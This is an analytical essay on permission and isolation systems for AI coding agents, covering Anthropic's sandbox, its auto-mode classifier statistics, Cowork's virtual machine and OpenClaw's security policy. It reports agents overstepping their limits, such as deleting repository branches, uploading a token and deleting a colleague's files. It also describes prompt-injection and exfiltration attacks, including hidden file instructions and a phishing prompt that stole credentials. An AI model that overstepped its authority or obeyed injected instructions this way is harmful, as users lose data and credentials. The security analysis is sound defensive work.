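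Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described approval fatigue and offered a sandbox as the remedy. The operating system limits which folders Claude's shell commands can change, and a proxy outside the sandbox limits which sites they can reach. Within those limits, commands can run without a prompt. Anthropic argued that each limit depends on the other. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if the network were open, and it could escape the sandbox and reach the network if its access to files were unrestricted. OpenAI's Windows prototype had the first of these weaknesses.

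The safety argument now relied more on the operating system than on the user's judgment. Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". This claim was too strong, because the sandbox covered only shell commands and a user could still approve a new site when asked. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still listed Claude's file tools and connected tool servers among the things that run outside the sandbox.

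Anthropic later reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84%, a figure that measures interruptions rather than harm. The remaining prompts should matter more because they concern actions outside the sandbox's limits, but the gain in safety still depends on how well the sandbox contains the commands that no longer need a prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported the drop in prompts as a fact and the improvement in safety as a company claim.

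*Claude Code for web* (Willison, writing as simonw, 2025) called sandboxing "the only approach to safety that feels credible to me". Willison also took Anthropic's interest in sandboxes as an admission that agents are far more productive when nobody has to approve each step. But Anthropic left the sandbox off by default, and users still had to enable it themselves in December 2026.

The copy of the October announcement on Claude's website appears to be an unfinished draft, with a placeholder for a missing link and alternative wordings run together. The alternatives differ mainly in style, so they don't suggest that editing hid a change in the argument. The copy doesn't contain the 84% figure.

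### March 2026: a model reviews the agent's actions

By March 2026, users were approving 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic explained that the sandbox was safe but had not solved the problem, because users had to configure each new capability and any task that needed the network or the host machine broke the isolation. Many people who were tired of prompts would probably skip all checks instead.

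Auto mode offered users a middle option. A separate language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional research preview, at first only for Team plan customers, and still recommended running it in isolated environments.

Anthropic listed four reasons an agent might do something dangerous:

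1. It is overeager. It understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it happened to find.
2. It makes an honest mistake, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
3. Someone has hijacked it through prompt injection.
4. The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

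In October, Anthropic had stressed prompt injection. The March design mainly addressed the first two reasons, because the company had examples of them in an internal incident log. Claude had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database. A sandbox does little to prevent such errors when the agent needs the access for its work, because the operating system can't distinguish the actions the user wanted from those the user didn't.

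Auto mode therefore has to judge what the user authorized. It allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without review because the user can inspect the edits later through version control. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they are the main route for prompt injection. Without the results, however, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

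Unlike most of the decision records described earlier, Anthropic's account reports tests of the designs it rejected. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gave no figures for either comparison.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err toward blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged.

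| Test | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code in Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the full system blocked about 40. To get that reduction, Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses among the overeager actions. The 17% therefore partly reflected a choice about how much interruption users would tolerate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, asking the agent to "clean up" a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the branch's history.

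### What 52 cases can show

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. A rate based on so few cases could easily have come out differently with another 52. Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The data are compatible with a classifier that misses one overeager action in eleven, and with one that misses almost one in three. For the 10,000 ordinary actions, the same formula gives 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic had measured the inconvenience of its system much more precisely than the danger.

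The count of nine is approximate. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the noise from a model that answers differently each time, but it doesn't add new cases.

The choice of cases matters too, and the interval doesn't account for it. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic said the set was small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

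In March, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and discussed whether it was acceptable. In its May retrospective, it wrote that auto mode "catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviors", which is apparently the same result stated as a success, and it left out the sample size. But it also wrote that model-based defenses can never be fully effective and can't stand alone, and the article covers vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's products.

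*Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of the system, soon tested it on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission were deliberately ambiguous. It found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure of 17%, partly because some of the agent's changes don't go through the classifier. The result shows how much Anthropic's figure depends on which cases the testers choose, but doesn't refute it, because these tasks are harder than everyday work.

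### August 2026: the check against 1,053 testers

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers would have to opt in for now.

Users were by then approving 97% of prompts, and Anthropic took this as a sign that many clicked without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to disagree with than shell commands, which could explain part of the gap, but the plan rejections show that users don't approve everything Claude presents.

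To find out how users respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automatic check's decisions on the same commands.

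The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
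| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably also harder for people to recognize.

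Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence in Anthropic's documents of approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Either most of them weren't reading the prompts even then, or they saw the danger and didn't think it mattered in a test.

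### Real sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

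This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing actions on high-stakes infrastructure themselves. Users who followed that advice would have used manual approval where a mistake could do the most damage, which would raise the manual figure even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic didn't report the number of sessions, any adjustment for the kind of work, or which model did the grading. If the grader was a Claude model, it might share the classifier's main weakness, which is mistaking something the user said for permission.

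Two outside organizations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate for these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warned that 7% was not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were built to find failures.

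Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models Anthropic listed when they ran in auto mode. In Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. The Claude result is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against Codex with full access and no reviewer. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version.

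### From the careful reviewer to the typical one

The largest change between March and August was in the standard of comparison. In March, Anthropic wrote that whether a 17% miss rate was acceptable depended on how a user already checked actions. It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action, because they would be replacing their own judgment with a classifier that sometimes errs. It intended auto mode for people who skipped checks and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort.

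In August, Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and concluded that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. This doesn't contradict the March statement, because the August study didn't test careful reviewers separately. Anthropic still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, but it did not repeat its March advice to run auto mode in an isolated environment. It also gave no new result for the set of real overeager actions, which it had promised in March to expand.

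The change of standard matters because of which users were switched to auto mode. Users who had pinned another default kept it, while those who had never set one received a notice and had their new sessions start in auto mode. Someone who read every prompt had no particular reason to change the original settings, so the new default also reached people for whom Anthropic had thought auto mode might be a step backward. Vonk (2026), who had been using auto mode by choice since at least June, makes a similar point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writing that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it".

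It is reasonable to judge a default by how people typically behave. A prompt that people approve without reading gives them little real protection, and many users had already stopped relying on prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some time skipped all permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off. For these sessions, even a classifier that misses some dangerous actions is an improvement. Judging the classifier against an ideal reviewer would have meant keeping a default that worked for few people.

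The tester study supports that argument less strongly than its size suggests. The testers weren't risking their own code and data or an employer's systems, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer looking at a command that would delete last month's work has more reason to stop. The real sessions can't show how much this matters, because nobody knows how many dangerous prompts users saw and refused.

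The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while most of the March misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging permission. Recognizing an obviously destructive command is easier than judging whether an action is permitted. The 89% and the earlier 83% therefore measure different abilities, and the difference between them isn't evidence of progress.

People also supervise an agent by interrupting it, which they can still do when Claude is in auto mode. In May, Anthropic reported that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. A study that counts only answers to prompts misses these interruptions.

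Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the evaluations and decided what counted as dangerous or harmful in much of the evidence. It also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make long tasks more practical. In the same announcement, it reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests. In March, it had described incidents that Claude caused, but in August it described three that auto mode prevented, including a command that would have stopped processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster.

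None of this is likely to reverse the main result. The testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands to match the check, and higher stakes would probably not improve attention that much for everyone. Anthropic's conclusion about typical users is well supported for obvious dangers, but there is much less evidence on whether automatic review was the best replacement for prompts. Anthropic did not compare it with a sandbox on by default, or with a system that asks people fewer, more meaningful questions. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the second alternative was worth testing.

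### Outside critics and a harder test

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison's response was to look harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is close to Willison's October 2025 position on sandboxes, so the August figures had changed Willison's view of approval prompts but not of what makes an agent safe.

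*Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, argues that a classifier is a filter and was never meant to be a security boundary. The post responds to a successful attack that a security blog demonstrated in August. Convective has a commercial interest because it sells AI deployment services, but Anthropic had said much the same in May. The practical problem is that Anthropic turned the filter on by default and left the security boundary optional.

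A November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested the harder problem of deciding what a user has authorized. It gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, and the requests were often vague. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the permission check approved the deletion.

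Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%) and 33 of the 52 that were within it (63%), and blocked the rest. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Codex's check approved 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Each agent proposed its own actions, so the checks judged different ones and these figures can't be used to rank the products.

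Claude Code's 54% miss rate is even less precise than the 17% from March, with a Wilson interval of about 35% to 72%. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 one time and 16 another. The rate of wrong blocks is also far above the 0.4% in Anthropic's test, but that test covered all kinds of everyday actions, while these tasks were mainly deletions, cancellations and restarts.

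Most of the errors occurred because the check had no access to the rule that applied. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so it is harsh to count these as failures of the check. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so sentences written by real users would probably help less. With the sentences in place from the start, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

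These results are the strongest reason to keep a person involved, although Yang and colleagues did not test human reviewers. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague has information that no classifier can recover from a vague request. The tester study couldn't measure that advantage because its participants were not working on their own projects. Users can supply the information by answering prompts or by stating limits at the start. Stating limits doesn't require constant attention, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong.

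By December 2026, current versions of Claude Code normally started terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommended manual approval for "Sensitive work, unfamiliar code". Anthropic had also extended the argument beyond programmers, writing in an October update to the August announcement that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It noted that the published data were specific to Claude Code. People who don't program are less able to judge a shell command, as Anthropic had argued in May, so prompts probably protect them even less. But the published tests don't show how often the check would miss a harmful action in the other apps.

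## Anthropic's account of the risks it missed

Before Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it had written that a model-based check can't stand alone. *How we contain Claude across products*, its May 2026 retrospective, describes the other part of its defense, which is limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By May such access was routine. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but each new permission increased the damage that one failure could do, so Anthropic put most of its engineering effort into these limits. Under four headings that begin "Risk we missed", it described places where the limits, or its assumptions about them, had failed.

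### Three products, three boundaries

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. Because nothing runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern was protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data separate. Claude Code has to work with a developer's own files and tools, so Anthropic at first relied on the developer to judge each risky action.

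Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, does office work on the user's desktop. Anthropic thought it unreasonable to expect a typical office worker to judge a shell command, so it ran Cowork in a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer, instead of relying on the user's approval. The user chose which folder Cowork could access, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, published in July, more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development, which fits Anthropic's view of the typical user.

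| Product | Main boundary | What the user must be able to judge | What a hijacked agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | The contents of the container |
| Claude Code | Approval prompts, with an optional sandbox | Shell commands | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Nothing | The folder the user has shared |

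The table follows Anthropic's comparison, which describes how the designs are meant to work. A Claude Code user who leaves the sandbox off and approves a harmful command can lose much more than the project folder.

### Project settings and the trust prompt

Claude Code can read settings from a project folder, which lets a team share them. These settings may include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Anthropic admitted that the program had read the settings before it asked, so a stranger's hook could run before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. The design had treated files on the user's disk as safe to process, although the developer might have just downloaded them.

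Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It wrote that each fix had "the same shape", leaving project settings alone until the user accepted the prompt. It advised other developers to treat opening a project like an incoming request from the internet.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe what are probably the same three reports, which they made for the security company Check Point. Their account of the first differs from Anthropic's. They say the trust prompt appeared before anything ran, and their hook started only after they accepted it. But the prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected Claude Code to ask again before it ran a command. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by making the warning clearer. The other two flaws match Anthropic's description. One let a project start programs before the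 user could read the prompt, and the other exposed the user's Anthropic access key.

Anthropic named no reporters, so it may have had a different hook report in mind. If it meant the same one, it merged two problems. Software that acts before the user agrees needs its steps reordered, while a prompt that doesn't explain what the user is agreeing to needs better wording. A developer who relied only on the retrospective could fix the order and still keep a misleading prompt.

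The dates also show that Anthropic took some time to reach its general rule. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the second flaw eight days after the first fix was complete. Anthropic fixed the third flaw at the end of December, two months after their report.

### Instructions that arrive through the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested colleagues with a phishing message that looked like ordinary teamwork and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One employee ran the prompt. Among routine setup steps, it told Claude to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Those runs all used the same prompt, which had already worked, so the result shows that the first success wasn't luck but doesn't measure how often such prompts succeed in general.

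The model's defenses depended on the assumption that users want whatever they type. Anthropic explained that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the instruction comes from the user. It added that a human contractor would have followed the same script, but it didn't test this claim, and a contractor who noticed the step might have asked why a setup task needed the credentials.

Anthropic reported no specific change to the product after the exercise. It concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's optional sandbox denies network access by default but lets commands read files outside the project. The automatic reviewer may have the same difficulty as the model, because it also relies on the user's messages.

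Staff also posted the working prompt from the test in Slack, the company's chat service, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### From approved destinations to approved functions

Cowork's network filter let the agent contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to that service, into an account the attacker controlled. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list.

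Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on which destinations the agent could safely contact. It now calls an allowlist a "capability grant", because adding a site gives the agent every function available there, including functions the product never uses.

A designer who treats an entry as a destination filter mainly checks whether the site's owner can be trusted, and Anthropic had no reason to distrust itself. But Anthropic's honesty gave no protection, because the service stores files for many customers and one of them could be an attacker. A designer who treats the entry as a grant of functions also has to ask who else can receive data through the site.

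Suppose that a company lets an agent contact the online storage service where it keeps its contracts. The agent only needs to download files from the company's account, but the allowlist entry also lets it upload files, publish them or send them to another customer's account. The company could limit access to its own account or to downloads, but the filter would then have to inspect each request, and encryption normally hides everything except the name of the site. The storage service may also add features that let the agent do more without any change to the allowlist. Anthropic made a similar point about tools hosted on the internet, which can change after a user has approved them.

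Anthropic restricted access to its own service by account. A proxy inside the virtual machine now decrypts traffic to the service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers had made a similar fix when they tied each access token to one tool server.

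The fix covered only the entry that had failed. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, a technical study of the product, found that the proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's service. For GitHub and the main sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages, the proxy checked the destination's name but did not read the contents, so those entries still filtered only by destination. Anthropic can recognize its own tokens, but it has no simple way to know which GitHub accounts a user wants the agent to use. Anthropic could have said in the retrospective that the fix was much narrower than its new understanding of allowlists.

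### A flaw reported before Cowork existed

The word "missed" is hardest to accept for this flaw because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in claude.ai and reported it on 25 October 2025, about eleven weeks before Cowork's release. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's own account, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope and called it a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic said that it should have accepted the report and that a mistake in its process was to blame. Rehberger added that correction to the published account, which makes the rest of the account more credible.

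Rehberger had also suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's later fix was very similar. Rehberger warned that other sites on the list might have the same weakness.

Anthropic nevertheless released Cowork with the flaw. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the flaw in Cowork. Its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* credited Rehberger and described the problem as "acknowledged but not remediated". TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that by 16 January Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

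In the retrospective, Anthropic attributed the discovery to "a third-party disclosure" without giving a date or mentioning the October report. A reader would assume that the flaw was first found in Cowork. Anthropic may not have understood the general lesson about allowlists until January, but it knew about this weakness before it released Cowork.

Anthropic also wrote that the model couldn't have helped because there was nothing anomalous for it to catch, but this is too strong. According to Embrace The Red, Claude refused many versions of the attack as suspicious before Rehberger found one that worked reliably. The model offered some protection, but it wasn't dependable enough to make up for a gap in the network filter. That is a better argument for fixing the filter than the one Anthropic gave.

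### Isolation that shut out the customer's security team

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. When corporate security teams asked why, Anthropic had to explain that the isolation around Claude also blocked their monitoring. Anthropic had designed the boundary to contain the agent and had apparently not considered that defenders needed to see activity inside it.

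Administrators can collect event logs afterward, but Anthropic conceded that this "is not the same as live monitoring". It advised other developers to "budget for this conversation early". In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still stated that audit logs and compliance exports did not include Cowork activity. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* reported that the compliance system now captured this activity, although endpoint software still could not see inside Cowork.

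Anthropic was open about leaving this problem unsolved, which counts in favor of its account. The admission was also easy to make, since it implies that the isolation is strong.

### Moving Cowork's agent out of the virtual machine

At first the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside Cowork's virtual machine. Felix, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, defended that design in an online discussion around March 2026, citing "hard guarantees at the boundary". In the retrospective, Anthropic explained the advantage by comparing Cowork with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine. Hidden instructions or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without protection. The original Cowork had no outside process that could make exceptions.

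Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer to improve reliability, leaving only code execution in the virtual machine. Previously, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. With the loop outside, Claude could keep responding. Anthropic didn't report how often these failures happened. It had made a similar change to another system, and wrote in an article that once the harness was outside the container, the harness could treat a crash as a failed tool call and start a new container.

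Local tool servers also moved out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and updates could break them. Some needed databases or other programs on the user's computer.

Anthropic described the security impact of moving the loop as "minimal", because the virtual machine still controlled which files and sites the agent's code could reach. That is fair as a description of the code, but Anthropic's June overview shows that Claude now also read and wrote files and fetched web pages outside the virtual machine, directly on the user's computer. A permission system in the application controlled what was allowed there.

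If the permission system works as intended, Claude can reach the same folders as before. But a fault in that system is more serious than in the original design, because the virtual machine no longer separates the file tools from the rest of the disk. Anthropic warned that it is easy to check a file's location without first following links, which is a mistake because a link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

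Anthropic's own conclusions also count against "minimal". It had praised the old design because nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, but in the new design the permission system can. It had also found that standard isolation software held up in its incidents while components it had built itself failed. For file access and web fetches, the redesign replaced standard isolation software with Anthropic's own components. The change may still have been sensible, since people can't use a product that won't start. It affected what a software fault could expose more than what Claude was supposed to reach, which changed little. Anthropic published no tests of either effect.

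Some customers may have been able to keep the stricter design. The *Authoritative spec* in cowork-harness, an unofficial reconstruction of Cowork's behavior, includes a setting that requires the full virtual machine. Anthropic didn't mention such an option in the retrospective.

The redesign was soon out of date for most new work. On 7 July, Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported that tasks now ran in the cloud by default. In cloud sessions, the loop and the code run together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and a network filter outside it checks all its traffic. Anthropic says the sandbox can't change or bypass this filter. This arrangement restores much of the original separation and is closer to claude.ai than to either earlier version of Cowork.

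Running tasks in the cloud has a different drawback, because Anthropic's servers process any local files that Claude opens. Claude still reaches those files through the desktop application, which has to check each request. When Anthropic announced the change, it emphasized that work could continue across devices. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that users of the newest version can no longer run tasks locally.

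### What the retrospective leaves out

The four headings in Anthropic's retrospective cover only some of the reported problems. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in Claude Code's network filter that Anthropic had fixed by the end of March 2026 but did not discuss in the retrospective. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), another company reported a weakness in Cowork's boundary that same month, and Anthropic declined to treat it as a security flaw because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer. In July, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that Cowork's virtual machine had a shared connection to the user's whole file system, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's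 statement that "nothing else on the host is visible".

Anthropic also said little about Cowork's control of the user's browser. If users install an extension, Claude can work in their own copy of Chrome, where they are logged in to other sites. Pluto Security points out that this happens outside the virtual machine and that Anthropic discloses it elsewhere. In the retrospective, Anthropic wrote that the original design confined Claude to the shared folder "until the user adds connectors". It may have counted the browser as a connector, but few readers would guess that. Anthropic did not say whether any customer had lost data through the flaws it described.

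Outsiders paid more attention to what Anthropic expected of users. When Cowork launched, Anthropic advised people to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging them to organize their desktops with Cowork, and quoted Willison's view that it was unfair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to spot suspicious actions. By May, Anthropic was justifying the virtual machine with much the same argument, applied to shell commands, but didn't mention that its launch advice had relied on users' vigilance.

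Later accounts mostly followed the company's version. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) had linked to PromptArmor's report in January and called the attack "a creative workaround". In May, Willison listed the same flaw among the "risks they missed", although PromptArmor had said Anthropic already knew about it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, published in July, again attributed the discovery to a third party and left out Rehberger's report.

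## OpenClaw: a security policy built on a trusted operator

The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, listed in advance which risks they would leave to the user, whereas Anthropic described risks after it had missed them. The list is part of a security policy that the maintainers rewrote several times in early 2026, and each version made their assumptions about users more explicit.

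OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or server and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services. It can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages in the user's name. A central program called the gateway checks who sent each message and passes it to the agent. Users can also connect other devices, called nodes, on which the agent can run commands. They can install plug-ins and "skills" that extend what the agent can do.

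Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It was renamed from Clawdbot to Moltbot after a trademark dispute in January 2026, and then to OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). At about that time, it had more than 85,000 GitHub stars, gained in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars by 26 August. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures show interest rather than use.

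*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, which took a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking the user. Suwansathit and colleagues report that researchers filed 470 security advisories, which are notices of individual flaws, between 31 January and 15 April.

### One trusted operator

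By 20 March 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* treated anyone who could pass the gateway's login check or edit its settings as a trusted operator with authority over the whole installation. The maintainers recommended one user per machine, one gateway per user, and separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

The maintainers did not extend this trust to the language model, which they described as "not a trusted principal". They told readers to assume that hidden instructions can manipulate it. Protection has to come from the controls around the model, such as login checks, rules about tools, the sandbox and approval prompts. The maintainers would treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it got past one of these controls.

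Two of the controls are off by default. The March policy listed the sandbox's default setting as "off". In May, OpenClaw's documentation added that commands run on the host machine without approval prompts by default, and called this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarize the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the agent to upload the user's tax documents. Under the default settings, the agent can run the upload command directly on the user's computer without approval. The maintainers would probably close a report about this attack because it didn't bypass the sandbox or the approval prompts, which were both off. If the user had turned on the sandbox and the email had led the agent to break out of it, the report would be in scope.

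An out-of-scope list therefore shows what a team relies on. For each exclusion, a reader can ask what must be true for the user to stay safe.

| Report the maintainers exclude | What the user's safety then depends on |
|---|---|
| Commands run on the host while the sandbox is off | The agent never follows a harmful instruction, or the user has turned the sandbox on |
| An option whose name begins with "dangerously" weakens the defaults | The operator understands the option before enabling it |
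| A plug-in the operator installed does something malicious | The operator can recognize a malicious plug-in beforehand |
| An attacker plants text in the agent's memory files | Nobody hostile can get text into those files |

The exclusion of "dangerously" options is the easiest to defend. The February release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) show how one such option came about. After a report from a user called tdjackey, the maintainers blocked by default a setting that let the sandbox share another container's network. They kept the old behavior available under a name that includes "dangerouslyAllow", so anyone who wanted it had to type a warning about the risk. People who later use an agent that somebody else configured don't get that warning, but the person who configured it had a fair chance to understand the risk.

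The sandbox exclusion works differently because a user who installs OpenClaw and changes no settings accepts the risk without making a choice.

Excluding memory files conflicts with the maintainers' own view of the model. They treat these files as trusted and write that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator boundary. But the files are in the agent's workspace, where the agent can write, so a hijacked agent could save a false note that later sessions would read as trusted. The maintainers didn't mention this route in the policy, although it follows from two things they wrote.

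### Six weeks of revisions

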